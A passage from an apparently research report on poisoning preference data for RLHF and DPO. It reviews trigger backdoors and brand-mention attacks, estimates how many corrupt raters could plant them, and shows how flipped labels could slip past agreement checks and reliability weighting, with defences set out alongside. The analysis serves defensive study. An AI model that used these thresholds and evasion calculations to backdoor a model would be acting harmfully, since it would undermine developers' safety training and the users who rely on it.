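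Even a successful attack might not stay hidden. In the published samples, policies trained with 10% of comparisons corrupted answered several harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. An average harmlessness score would miss this, since an ellipsis is harmless, but a person reading the answers would notice. The researchers acknowledge that their training setup sometimes produced poor text, so the corruption may not be the only cause.

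### The same gap in other attacks

Baumgärtner and colleagues did not use a trigger, but they measured more closely how an attack carries over from the reward model to the policy. They ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six entities, two sentiments and two datasets. Their reward model had 3 billion parameters and their policy had 11 billion. Instead of PPO, they used best-of-N training, in which the policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the policy learns to imitate it. They repeated this three times.

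A clean reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data scored the planted replies above the originally preferred ones 22% of the time on average. A model trained on the same data with the 2,000 poisoned pairs inserted did so 88% of the time. On the larger Reddit dataset, 3,500 pairs raised the figure from 65% to 90%. The clean model already tended to prefer the planted replies there, so the attack had less to change. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% to 73% on both datasets.

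Of the 24 attacks, 18 also reached the policy, meaning that planted mentions increased over the three rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Several attacks made the mentions so frequent that a developer could hardly miss them. When the aim was praise, each of the six entities on Anthropic's data ended up in at least 95% of these answers.

Two approximate thresholds separated the successes from the failures. The reward model had to prefer the planted reply in at least 82.8% of the test comparisons, with one weak exception at 71.4%. The attack succeeded whenever the model from the supervised stage already mentioned the entity as intended in more than 5.3% of its answers. If mentions were spread evenly over prompts, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contained the planted content would be 83% at a rate of 5.3% and 28% at a rate of 1% (own calculation).

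The supervised stage helped these attacks because its examples included 1,000 or 2,000 planted replies. An attacker who can corrupt only the reward model depends on the clean policy already producing the desired content often enough. This is plausible for the name of a famous company but less so for detailed compliance with criminal requests.

It also explains why PPO amplified RankPoison's modest effect on the reward model. Any policy's answers vary in length, so PPO always has longer ones to reinforce.

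DPO has no separate reward model, but a similar gap can still appear. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons, after corrupting 10% of them. The trigger was a topic instead of a word. Prompts related to AI were supposed to elicit an unrequested negative opinion of AI. The study compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers in a corrupted comparison with how often they wrote the answers the attack was meant to produce when given new prompts. The attack made such answers more common, but the learned preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote.

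### Random and chosen flips under DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same 42,537 comparisons as Rando and Tramèr and corrupted some of them in the same way, by adding a trigger and flipping the label. When they chose which comparisons to corrupt at random, they needed about 4% to 5% of the data to plant the trigger with DPO, similar to the share needed with PPO. The two methods also gave similar results when they compared them directly at 10%, so DPO is not obviously easier to corrupt with random flips.

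The paper's best-known figure is much lower, at 0.5%, but achieving it requires more than a rater can normally do. The researchers first trained a clean model with DPO on the whole dataset. They then used the model's implied rewards to find the comparisons where the safer answer scored furthest above the other, and corrupted those.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the answers averaged 3.42 with 212 selected comparisons, 2.26 with 212 random ones and 3.43 with about 1,700 random ones. After two passes, the averages were 2.09 with the selected comparisons and 1.99 with the same number of random ones, so the advantage of selection depended on longer training.

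The result was also weaker on the other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, where 212 chosen comparisons were much less effective than 1,700 random ones on a harmfulness measure based on a clean reward model. With 425 chosen comparisons (1%), the attack was about as strong as with 1,700 random ones (4%) on Llama and Gemma, and stronger on Mistral.

A rater couldn't rely on a list of comparisons chosen with another model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, and Llama shared almost none with either. Flipping such clear cases would probably also lower a rater's agreement score more than flipping random ones. Random corruption is therefore the more realistic guide to what a rater could do under DPO.

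A lower β, meaning a weaker drift penalty, also let the same corrupted data do more damage.

### How the effect grows with the poison share

*PoisonBench* tested two trigger attacks on its 22 models, again with DPO. The trigger was the ordinary question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

In the first attack, a language model rewrote preferred answers so that they mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The benchmark corrupted 3% of Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons this way, or about 4,800 (own arithmetic). Averaged over the four targets, mentions in response to the trigger rose by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points depending on the model, so no single number of corrupted comparisons can be right for all models.

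The second attack is closer to what a malicious rater could do, since it leaves the answers alone and only adds the trigger and flips the label. It corrupted 3,098 comparisons (5%) in UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The flipped pairs were close in overall quality but differed in the targeted quality. For Llama-3-8B, the same number of flips had very different effects depending on the target. The trigger lowered the average helpfulness score from 63.7 to about 15.8, but attacks on honesty lowered the honesty score only from 71.0 to 64.1 (own arithmetic from the reported drops).

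To see how the first attack depends on the amount of corruption, the researchers varied the share from 0.01% to 5%. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, they fitted the formula

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla, r is the poison share and log is the natural logarithm. Each additional percentage point of corruption then multiplies mentions by about 4.2. The formula gives these values (own calculations):

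| Poison share | Predicted share of answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

The formula doesn't seem to support the conclusion in *PoisonBench* that even a minimal amount of corruption can substantially change a model's behaviour, since corrupting half a percent of comparisons only doubles a tiny number and most of the increase comes after 3%. The formula also can't hold for every target, because the version fitted to the same model's mentions of Trump would put them in 189% of answers at a share of 3%. The shape of the relationship is unclear too, because a footnote in the paper describes both axes of the graph as logarithmic, but the fitted formula uses the share itself, not its logarithm.

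The choice of trigger also made a large difference. Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 96.6 percentage points with the trigger SUDO, but by only 6.7 with "please" and 5.6 with "What do you think?". Honest prompts often contain "please", so the honest comparisons may have counteracted that trigger, as the simplified model would predict. But the equally ordinary word "think" produced a rise of 56.8 points, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers observed that phrases that didn't fit the rest of the prompt tended to work best.

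Words that never appeared in the corrupted data can also activate a trigger. Llama-3-8B was trained on corrupted prompts labelled with the years 2024 and 2025, and honest prompts labelled 2022 and 2023. It was just as unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 as when it gave 2024 or 2025. When the trigger was "What do you think?", rephrasing it as "What are your thoughts?" preserved less than half of the effect on helpfulness, and other paraphrases preserved less.

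### The experiments side by side

These studies differ so much in what the attacker controls that their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Models and training | Comparisons | Attacker's powers | Poison share | Count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B, reward model | 42,537 | Adds a word to the prompt, flips the label | 0.5% | 212 | Triggered accuracy falls from 73.3% to 42.5% |
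| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B, PPO | 42,537 | Same, with prompts reused in PPO | 5% | about 2,100 | Policy gives harmful answers when triggered |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 3B and 11B, best-of-N | 43,835 | Inserts whole pairs, also corrupts supervised data, no trigger | 4.6% | 2,000 | 10 of 12 attacks reach the policy |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 3B and 11B, best-of-N | 348,718 | Same | 1.0% | 3,500 | 8 of 12 attacks reach the policy |
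| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Three 7B models, DPO | 42,537 | Adds a word, flips random labels | 4–5% | about 1,700–2,100 | Harmful answers when triggered |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Three 7B models, DPO | 42,537 | Same, but chooses flips with a clean model | 0.5% | 212 | Matches 4% random flips on Llama 2 after five passes, weaker on the others |
| *PoisonBench* | 22 models, DPO | 160,800 | Adds a phrase, rewrites the preferred answer | 3% | about 4,800 | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 81.9 points |
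| *PoisonBench* | 22 models, DPO | 61,966 | Adds a phrase, flips chosen labels | 5% | 3,098 | Helpfulness falls by 21 to 58 points |

All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 32 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr found that the two model sizes they tested were about equally vulnerable, while the trend with size in *PoisonBench* was mixed. Neither result is much evidence of how vulnerable the far larger models that leading developers train today would be.

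### Share or count

Suppose a developer has a million comparisons instead of 42,537. An attacker would need to corrupt 5,000 of them if success depends on reaching a 0.5% share, but only 212, or 0.02% of the data, if it depends on the count (own arithmetic). An experiment that varies the amount of corruption in a dataset of fixed size can't show which one matters, because the share and the count rise together.

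Rando and Tramèr argue that the share matters more, at least for the policy. Two PPO passes at 3% expose the policy to a triggered prompt about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130 times for one pass at 5% (own arithmetic), but the two passes produced a weaker trigger. However, the two policies learned from different reward models. The reward model trained at 3% ranked 38.2% of triggered comparisons correctly, while the one trained at 5% ranked 28.2% correctly. The 3% policy therefore had a weaker reward signal for the trigger, which could explain the difference by itself.

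In an additional test, Baumgärtner and colleagues inserted 2,000 pairs into the Reddit data, the same number as in Anthropic's data but only about an eighth of the share. The reward model's preference for planted replies rose by 14 percentage points with the Reddit data and by 66 with Anthropic's (own arithmetic). This suggests that a larger dataset dilutes an attack, but the evidence is weak. The reward model trained on clean Reddit data already preferred the planted replies most of the time, so its preference had less room to rise. The attack also used no trigger, so honest labels could work against it.

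For a secret word, the simplified model suggests that the number of corrupted comparisons matters more than their share of the data. Honest comparisons don't push on v, so over one pass of training at a fixed learning rate, the total push depends on how many comparisons are corrupted. Adding honest comparisons doesn't reduce that push, but it may strengthen w and so somewhat increase the v needed for the trigger to work. A penalty on large parameters could also make v harder to change.

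Developers usually run PPO on a limited number of prompts, such as the 31,000 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. If a developer drew these at random from a million comparisons of which 212 contained the trigger, only about 7 triggered prompts would reach PPO (own calculation). Whether the policy learns the trigger could therefore depend on the share of comparisons that contain it, even if corrupting the reward model depends on their number. DPO would not offer this protection, because it trains the policy on every comparison.

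The strongest evidence on how many corrupted examples it takes to plant a trigger comes from earlier stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted triggers during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. They tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across these sizes, and they report the same pattern for fine-tuning.

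This makes it risky to assume that a large preference dataset is safe, but it doesn't show that the same holds for comparisons. A poisoned document can contain the exact text the attacker wants the model to produce after the trigger, so the model only has to imitate it. A comparison only ranks two answers, and under PPO the policy then has to find the rewarded behaviour itself.

Experiments with both routes confirm that they differ. When *PoisonBench* moved its attack on brand and political mentions to supervised fine-tuning, the average rise in mentions for the small model Phi-2 went from 3.6 to 86.4 percentage points. But when Rando and Tramèr used supervised learning alone, with 5% and 10% of the data corrupted, the trigger did not generalize to new requests and subjects as it had under PPO. Supervised training seems to plant a particular phrase well but a general willingness to comply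 poorly, so the number of corrupted examples it needs could be too low or too high an estimate for comparisons.

A direct test would add the same 212 triggered comparisons to progressively larger sets of honest ones, then train a reward model and a policy on each combined set. None of the trigger experiments in the table did this.

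## From corrupted comparisons to corrupt raters

Poisoning experiments measure the size of an attack in corrupted comparisons, but a developer worried about sabotage needs to know how many raters it would take. Dividing the number of corrupted comparisons an attack needs by the number one rater can corrupt without failing the agreement check gives the number of raters. Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

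If 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, equally split 42,500 comparisons, about as many as Rando and Tramèr used, each rater labels about 1,062. With the 12.5% allowance from the earlier example (a 70% threshold, 80% honest agreement overall and 90% on the targeted comparisons), each can corrupt about 133. Two raters could then produce the 212 corrupted comparisons that misled the reward model. Sixteen could produce the 5%, here 2,125 comparisons, that carried the trigger through to the policy.

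The size of the dataset cancels out of this calculation, which leaves a simple rule:

share of the work done by malicious raters = poison share / allowance

Malicious raters must do 4% of the work to poison 0.5% of the comparisons, and 40% to poison 5%. Reaching RankPoison's minimum of 3% for longer answers would take 24% of the work, or 10 raters out of 40.

The rule assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the data. If it needs a fixed number of comparisons, as might be true of a secret word in a reward model, larger datasets make sabotage easier. With 425,000 comparisons and the same 40 raters, a single rater could supply all 212 comparisons using only a sixth of their allowance.

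### When a few people do most of the work

Real raters rarely share the work equally. The comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's experiment came from Anthropic's data collection, in which roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. Four percent of 42,500 is 1,700 comparisons, and 12.5% of that is 212. One rater with average output in this group could therefore have corrupted enough comparisons to mislead the reward model, and ten could have corrupted 5% of all comparisons.

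This estimate is rough. The 80% figure covers all the data Bai and colleagues had collected when they reviewed their workers, including helpfulness comparisons, and the workforce changed during the project, so the same people may have done a larger or smaller share of the harmlessness work.

Anthropic also had no agreement filter, so the allowance didn't limit anyone. A prolific rater could have flipped all 1,700 labels, and two such raters would have been enough to reach 5%.

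| Raters | Flips per rater | Raters for 212 flips | Raters for 2,125 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with equal work, full allowance of 12.5% | 133 | 2 | 16 |
| 40 with equal work, half the allowance | 66 | 4 | 32 |
| 40 with equal work, random targets (allowance 16.7%) | 177 | 2 | 12 |
| Prolific raters, full allowance of 12.5% | 212 | 1 | 10 |
| Prolific raters, no agreement filter | 1,700 | 1 | 2 |

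The third row may be the closest match to the experiment, because Rando and Tramèr corrupted comparisons at random. Honest raters agree as often on random targets as on everything else (80% of the time in this example), so each flip lowers a malicious rater's score by less.

An agreement filter is thus much more effective against the larger attack than the smaller one. It raises the number of prolific raters needed to corrupt 5% of comparisons from two to ten, but one is still enough to corrupt 0.5%.

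Sampling error raises the number of malicious raters needed even more. With 100 audited comparisons, a rater who uses the whole allowance passes a 70% threshold about 55% of the time. If the developer discards every label from raters who fail, about 9 of the 16 malicious raters would remain on average, and about 29 of the 40 raters would have to be malicious for 16 to remain. Using half the allowance raises each rater's chance of passing to about 90%, but then 32 malicious raters have to pass.

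Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. The conversion supports that view where many people share the labelling and the developer checks agreement. The support is weaker where a handful of people do most of the labelling, or where one person controls several accounts.

### Why one rater's flips may do less

The experiment spread its corrupted comparisons across the whole dataset. A single rater's flips would reflect that person's favourite subjects and writing style, which could make the trigger less general. The evidence from Rando and Tramèr's attack on comparisons about murder is mixed, since it misled the reward model less than random corruption at 0.5% but more at 1%.

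The comparisons would also come in clusters. Bai and colleagues report that a conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so 212 comparisons would take only about 53 conversations. That is little work for one person, but it gives the reward model fewer than 212 independent examples of the trigger.

In Anthropic's harmlessness task, raters picked the *more* harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. A rater who wanted to flip the label had to pick the less harmful reply, which would steer the conversation away from harm. The next two replies might then differ less in harmfulness, so that flipping their label would corrupt the reward model less. Rando and Tramèr's simulation left out this effect because they flipped labels in finished conversations, where the later replies stayed the same.

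### When some raters count for more

Suppose the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its rater's reliability weight, and a group of malicious raters has weights 1.5 times the average. If the effect of a flip is proportional to its weight, they need only two thirds as many flips, and the number of malicious raters needed falls from 16 to 11.

A malicious rater would struggle to get such a weight, however, because flips lower agreement. Suppose weights are proportional to how far a rater's agreement exceeds the 50% expected from guessing, and honest raters, who agree 80% of the time, have a weight of 1. A camouflaged rater who uses the full allowance agrees 70% of the time and gets a weight of 0.67. Their 133 flips then count as about 89, so weighting raises the number of raters the attack needs from 16 to 24.

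Even a perfect rater couldn't reach a weight of 1.5 in this example. If honest raters are equally accurate and agree with each other 80% of the time, each is right 89% of the time. A perfect rater would therefore agree with them 89% of the time, for a weight of 1.29. The reliability scores that Huang and colleagues estimated for MultiPref suggest a similar range. A score of 0.80, at the top of the range where most raters fell, is 1.24 times the mean of 0.646.

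The reduction from 16 raters to 11 is therefore realistic only if the flips don't affect the weight. That could happen if the developer sets weights during a trial period and never updates them, bases them on qualifications, or audits few comparisons of the kind the rater corrupts.

The calculation also covers only the reward model. Eleven raters would put about 1,460 triggered prompts into the data, or 3.4%. A reliability weight can increase each prompt's effect on the reward model, but it doesn't increase the number of triggered prompts used in PPO. One PPO pass at 3% corruption was not enough in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, so 11 weighted raters might mislead the reward model as much as 16 unweighted ones and still fail to corrupt the policy.

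#### A minimum for weighted flips

The lower bound in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* treats every flip alike, but it extends to weighted labels. If a comparison has weight w, flipping its label changes the gradient by w times as much as before. Under the paper's assumptions about answer features, this change is at most 2βw, so an attacker who wants training to end exactly at a chosen target needs

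total weight of the flipped comparisons ≥ ‖g_w‖ / (2β)

Here g_w is the gradient of the weighted, uncorrupted loss at the attacker's target. If no malicious rater has a weight above W, the attacker needs at least ‖g_w‖ / (2βW) flips.

A weight of 1.5 doesn't always cut this minimum by a third, because weighting changes the target gradient too. For example, honest raters split the earlier group of 100 similar comparisons 88 to 12. Suppose the malicious rater has a weight of 1.5, everyone else has a weight of 1, and the malicious rater flips k labels that would have favoured the better answer. The total weight for the better answer falls to 88 − k, and the total for the worse one rises to 12 + 1.5k. These are equal when k is 30.4, which is a fifth less than the 38 needed without weights.

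The gradient gives the same answer. At a tie, its length is 38 without weights and 45.6 with them, because the malicious rater's labels would also have counted for more if they had been honest. Dividing 45.6 by 1.5 gives 30.4. With a secret word, no honest labels counteract the flips, so the full reduction of a third is more plausible.

Grouping the flips by rater turns the bound into one about people. If rater j labels n_j comparisons, has an allowance of f_j and a weight of w_j, a group of malicious raters can reach the target only if

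the sum of w_j × f_j × n_j over the group ≥ ‖g_w‖ / (2β)

The earlier example of this bound needed at least 500 flips. With 133 flips each and equal weights, that takes at least four raters.

This extension requires weights that stay the same when labels change. If the developer estimates the weights from agreement, each flipped label can change the weights of the malicious rater and of everyone who shares comparisons with that rater. The inequality still holds with the post-attack weights, but the developer can't calculate those in advance.

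For a reward model with fixed features, the same argument works without β, so the minimum becomes ‖g_w‖/2. The paper also derives the effect of a flip on a reward model that learns its own features, but that effect depends on the model's current parameters, and the simple bound no longer applies.

### One trusted rater against two or three

Dawid-Skene can let one rater with a good record overrule two colleagues, as in the earlier example with Ana. When there are two possible labels, each equally likely to be correct, it weights each rater's vote by the log-odds of their accuracy p, log(p / (1 − p)), and picks the label with the larger total.

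A rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.80 contributes 1.386 to the vote. Raters with accuracies of 0.646 contribute 0.601 each, so the first rater outvotes two of them (1.203 together) but loses to three (1.804).

This result is fragile because, under the model, the lone rater's label has only a 55% chance of being correct, and two colleagues with accuracies just above 0.667 would outvote the lone rater. The colleagues' assumed accuracy of 0.646 is MultiPref's mean reliability score, which probably understates their accuracy in a two-way choice. If each were right 84% of the time, the figure implied by agreement among InstructGPT's raters, the lone rater would need an estimated accuracy above 96% to outvote them.

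RGPO would reduce the influence of this label, but not by much. The lone rater holds 38% of the reliability-weighted vote and the two colleagues hold 62%, which gives a consistency of only 0.04. With the scaling coefficient λ at its default of 1, the comparison gets a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one. The flipped label therefore keeps 59% of the weight it would have if the raters were unanimous, even though most of the weighted vote opposed it.

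Huang and colleagues tried other ways of scaling the weights, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. The second column below applies their formulas to this example, and the third gives the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Scaling | Strength of the contested label, relative to a unanimous one | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight equals consistency) | 4% | 35.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 55% | 36.1% |
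| λ = 1 | 59% | 38.3% |
| λ = 3 | 77% | 39.1% |

The setting with the best win rate here also gives the contested label the most influence. On Arena-Hard, λ = 1 did best, so the experiments don't show that quality always improves as protection weakens. But the experiments included no malicious raters. A developer who tunes λ on ordinary benchmarks could weaken the protection without noticing.

### What several labels, caps and deletions can do

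Collecting more labels per comparison makes it harder for a malicious rater to corrupt the data alone. If the majority of three labels decides, one rater's flipped label changes the result only when the other two raters disagree. On comparisons where honest raters agree 90% of the time, that is 10% of cases.

Each comparison also has three chances of reaching a malicious rater, which offsets part of this protection. If malicious raters rarely share a comparison, the share of results they change is 3(1 − t) times what it would be with single labels, where t is honest agreement on the targeted comparisons. Several labels therefore protect clear comparisons much better than close calls. At t = 0.90 the factor is 0.3, and corrupting 0.5% of the results takes six raters out of 40 instead of two. The factor rises to 0.6 at t = 0.80 and to 1 at t = 2/3, where the majority vote gives no protection.

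Raters who work together can control a comparison whenever two of them are among its three labellers. Random assignment makes this rare. Two colluders in a pool of 40 raters would both label about 0.4% of comparisons, or 163 out of 42,500, which is fewer than the 212 in the trigger experiment. Three colluders would hold a majority on about 480. A developer who lets raters choose their own tasks loses this protection, because colluders could choose the same comparisons.

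Capping the weights stops one trusted rater from overruling several others. In the Dawid-Skene example, treating every accuracy above 0.76 as 0.76 would let two colleagues with accuracies of 0.646 outvote the trusted rater. The cap would also overrule some honest experts. If an expert who is right 95% of the time disagrees with those two colleagues, the expert's label has an 85% chance of being correct, but the capped model would reject it.

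Developers can also drop disputed comparisons. RGPO already removes those it infers to be ties, and a developer could also remove any whose inferred label is less than 60% likely to be correct, which would include the one the lone rater flipped. This is a strong defence against a secret word, because the model learns nothing about the word from a deleted comparison.

Dropping disputed comparisons is weaker against a general bias, because a malicious rater can start disputes to get honest evidence deleted. In the group split 88 to 12, deleting 38 comparisons that favour the better answer lowers the best-fitting reward gap from 2 to 1.43, whereas flipping 38 removes the gap completely. Reaching a tie would take 76 deletions, so dropping disputed comparisons doubles the attacker's work in this example, but it also loses honest data on contested subjects.

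All these defences need several labels per comparison, at least for the subjects that matter most.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have combined identified raters, an agreement filter and a camouflaged attacker, and then trained a reward model on the labels that passed. The conversions above therefore join results from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested them directly.

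Some studies come close to modelling malicious raters who keep high agreement scores. Wang and colleagues motivate RankPoison with annotators who deliberately give misleading rankings, but they don't model individual raters or an agreement check. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) mentions malicious annotators who label hate speech or misinformation as desirable. Its defence, R³M, treats corrupted labels as outliers. It learns a separate correction for each comparison alongside the reward model and penalizes the total size of the corrections so that most stay at zero.

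R³M outperformed standard RLHF on every task in the study. But it corrects each comparison separately, so it doesn't use the fact that one person may have produced many of the outliers. It might also miss a trigger, because once a reward model has learned what the secret word does, the corrupted labels fit its predictions and no longer look like outliers.

Even when raters are honest, it is an open question whether filtering or weighting them by consistency would improve a reward model, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. They found that the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire.

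An experiment could test the conversions by dividing Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons among 40 simulated raters, once equally and once with 20 raters doing 80% of the work. Assigning each conversation to one rater would reproduce the clustering of real data. A clean reward model's predicted probabilities, adjusted to match the agreement rates of real people, could supply second labels for a random 5% overlap set.

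The researchers would then turn some raters into camouflaged attackers who add a trigger and flip labels on a chosen fraction of their comparisons. They would remove everyone below the threshold and train a reward model on the rest. Three controls would help to explain the result:

- the same number of flips spread over all raters, as in existing poisoning experiments
- careless raters with the same agreement scores as the attackers
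- the same attack without an agreement filter

The most informative first test would have one prolific rater corrupt 212 comparisons while staying above the threshold. If the reward model's accuracy on triggered comparisons fell from about 73% to about 42%, one person's flips would be as harmful as flips scattered over the dataset. If accuracy stayed near 73%, the conversion would overstate what a single rater can do. The researchers could then vary the number of attackers, the size of the overlap set and the weighting method, and run PPO on the reward models the attack changed most.

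Simulated disagreement may be more regular than real disagreement, so the design also needs real raters. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters and has four labels per comparison. Researchers could train on one label per comparison and use the other three to measure agreement. Each rater would contribute about 46 training labels and could flip about 6 of them under the 12.5% allowance, so a poison share of 0.5% would require about nine raters. Those raters would flip only 52 labels in total, which might be too few to plant a trigger. A failure to plant one at 0.5% would be hard to interpret unless the researchers also tested larger shares and scattered the same number of flips over all raters.

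## Would corruption of safety comparisons escape agreement checks?

A rater who wants a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, or to refuse harmless ones, gains little by flipping labels on recipes and spreadsheets. They could label all of that work honestly and reverse only the comparisons that bear on safety, such as a choice between a refusal and instructions for a burglary. The argument that nobody would notice has four steps:

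- Safety comparisons are a small part of a rater's work.
- Agreement checks average over all of that work.
- Reversing every safety comparison therefore barely changes the rater's score.
- Those few labels nevertheless largely determine what the finished model refuses.

A rater who corrupts only safety comparisons can escape agreement checks if the developer keeps a single score for each rater. Scoring safety comparisons separately would usually expose the rater, but only if honest people mostly agree about safety, and the evidence on that is mixed. Safety labels as a whole strongly affect refusals, but one rater often supplies only a few of those labels.

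### What a single score hides

Suppose 5% of a rater's comparisons concern safety. Honest raters agree on 90% of these and on 80% of all comparisons. A rater who reverses every safety label agrees on only 10% of them, so their overall agreement rate falls by

0.05 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.04

or from 80% to 76% (own calculation, like the other figures in this section that have no named source). With 100 audited comparisons, this drop is one standard error. An auditor would find about 24 disagreements instead of 20, and the rater would pass a 70% threshold about 93% of the time.

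Honest raters can easily differ from one another by four points, so the score would look ordinary even in a larger audit.

The 5% share is an assumption, and real shares vary widely. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which human safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's data. At that share, a rater who reversed every safety comparison would lose 0.8 points of agreement. In Anthropic's public dataset, about 26% of comparisons concern harmlessness. A rater with that mix of work would lose 21 points, enough to fall below most thresholds.

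Safety comparisons can also make up a different share of one rater's work than of the whole dataset. The annotators in the OpenAI experiment had labelled similar safety prompts for several months, so safety may have been most of their job.

### Scoring safety comparisons separately

The developer could measure agreement on safety comparisons alone. If the developer audits 100 of the rater's comparisons at random, about five will concern safety. Suppose the developer flags anyone who matches the second label on two or fewer of those five. If honest raters match the second label 90% of the time, this rule catches 99% of raters who reverse every safety label and wrongly flags under 1% of honest ones. If honest raters match it only 65% of the time, the rule catches 76% of the raters who reverse their labels and wrongly flags 24% of honest ones.

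| Honest agreement on safety | Points lost from the overall score | Full reversals flagged | Honest raters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 3.0 | 94% | 6% |
| 70% | 2.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 65% | 1.5 | 76% | 24% |

False alarms matter more than you would expect from the percentages, because most raters are honest. If one of 40 raters is a saboteur and honest agreement is 90%, a flagged rater has about a 75% chance of being the saboteur. At 65% agreement, the rule flags about nine honest raters, and that chance falls to 8%.

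The rule is also weaker against partial reversals. A rater who reverses a random half of their safety labels has a 50% match rate on those comparisons, whatever their honest match rate would be, so the rule catches that rater half the time.

Auditing more safety comparisons would help. Suppose the developer flags anyone who matches on fewer than half of them. At 65% agreement, it needs about 60 per rater to keep the chances of flagging an honest rater and of missing a malicious one each below 1%. If the developer audits a random 5% of all work, a rater would have to label 24,000 comparisons before 60 safety comparisons had been audited. If it instead sends every safety comparison to a second rater, 1,200 comparisons are enough, and total labelling rises by only 5%.

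### How much honest raters disagree about safety

The closest evidence comes from two related projects at Peking University, whose agreement figures differ widely. *Safe RLHF* reports 66.5% agreement on safety. At that rate, the five-comparison rule would catch 79% of raters who reverse every safety comparison, but it would also flag 21% of honest raters.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports higher agreement for the later project. Crowdworkers matched researchers 83.8% of the time, and agreement between other pairs of groups, including GPT-4, ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. At 83.8% agreement, the rule would catch 97% of full reversals and flag 3% of honest raters. But the annotators saw GPT-4's recommended labels and reasoning before deciding, which probably raised agreement. The paper gives no figure for agreement between two crowdworkers.

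It also matters what the raters' labels are checked against. In *Safe RLHF*, researchers inspected 10% of the work and approved at least 90% of the labels when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately. If two raters each match a researcher's choices 90% of the time, they must match each other at least 80% of the time. The approval rate therefore can't be the rate at which researchers would have chosen the same answers on the comparisons that produced the 66.5% agreement. The inspectors may have approved labels they found acceptable but wouldn't have chosen themselves, or the two checks may have covered different comparisons. A flipped label on a close call could pass an inspection that asks only whether the label is acceptable.

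#### Judging one reply at a time

In most other studies, raters judge whether a single prompt or reply is harmful. The figures from these studies don't translate directly into agreement on comparisons, but they show how much people's ideas of harm differ.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model all gave the same label to 90.3% of 1,050 prompt-reply pairs, but one person marked 161 pairs harmful and the other marked 103. Because harmful labels were rare, a rater who called everything safe would have matched the first person 85% of the time and the second 90%. High agreement would therefore do little to protect against a rater who approved every harmful reply. Comparisons avoid this problem if the safer answer appears equally often in each position.

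People agree less on borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether these were harmful, which corresponds to about 78% agreement if half of the prompts are harmful. Their labels contradicted the original dataset's on 27.5% of prompts.

At the other extreme, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate the harmfulness of models' replies on a five-point scale. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They still disagreed noticeably about the most harmful replies from one of the models.

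Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, raters showed almost no agreement beyond chance about pity (kappa 0.09) and little about erasure (0.18). They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. A single safety score can therefore combine subjects where a reversal would stand out with subjects where it would look like ordinary disagreement.

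*DisaBench* also gives some reason to expect that raters agree more when they compare replies than when they rate each one separately. Its four raters used the harm scale very differently, with median ratings from 2 to 4, but ranked the categories of harm almost identically. A comparison requires only a ranking, so differences in strictness matter less. However, ranking broad categories is easier than choosing between two similar replies.

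Some disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent, and no second rater could reliably agree with inconsistent labels. Ghafouri and colleagues studied pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. On 16.7% of these pairs, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

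The two projects that used comparisons would need audits of different sizes. At 84% agreement, auditing nine safety comparisons per rater would keep both kinds of error below 1%, while at 66.5% it would take about 50.

### Whom a strict filter removes

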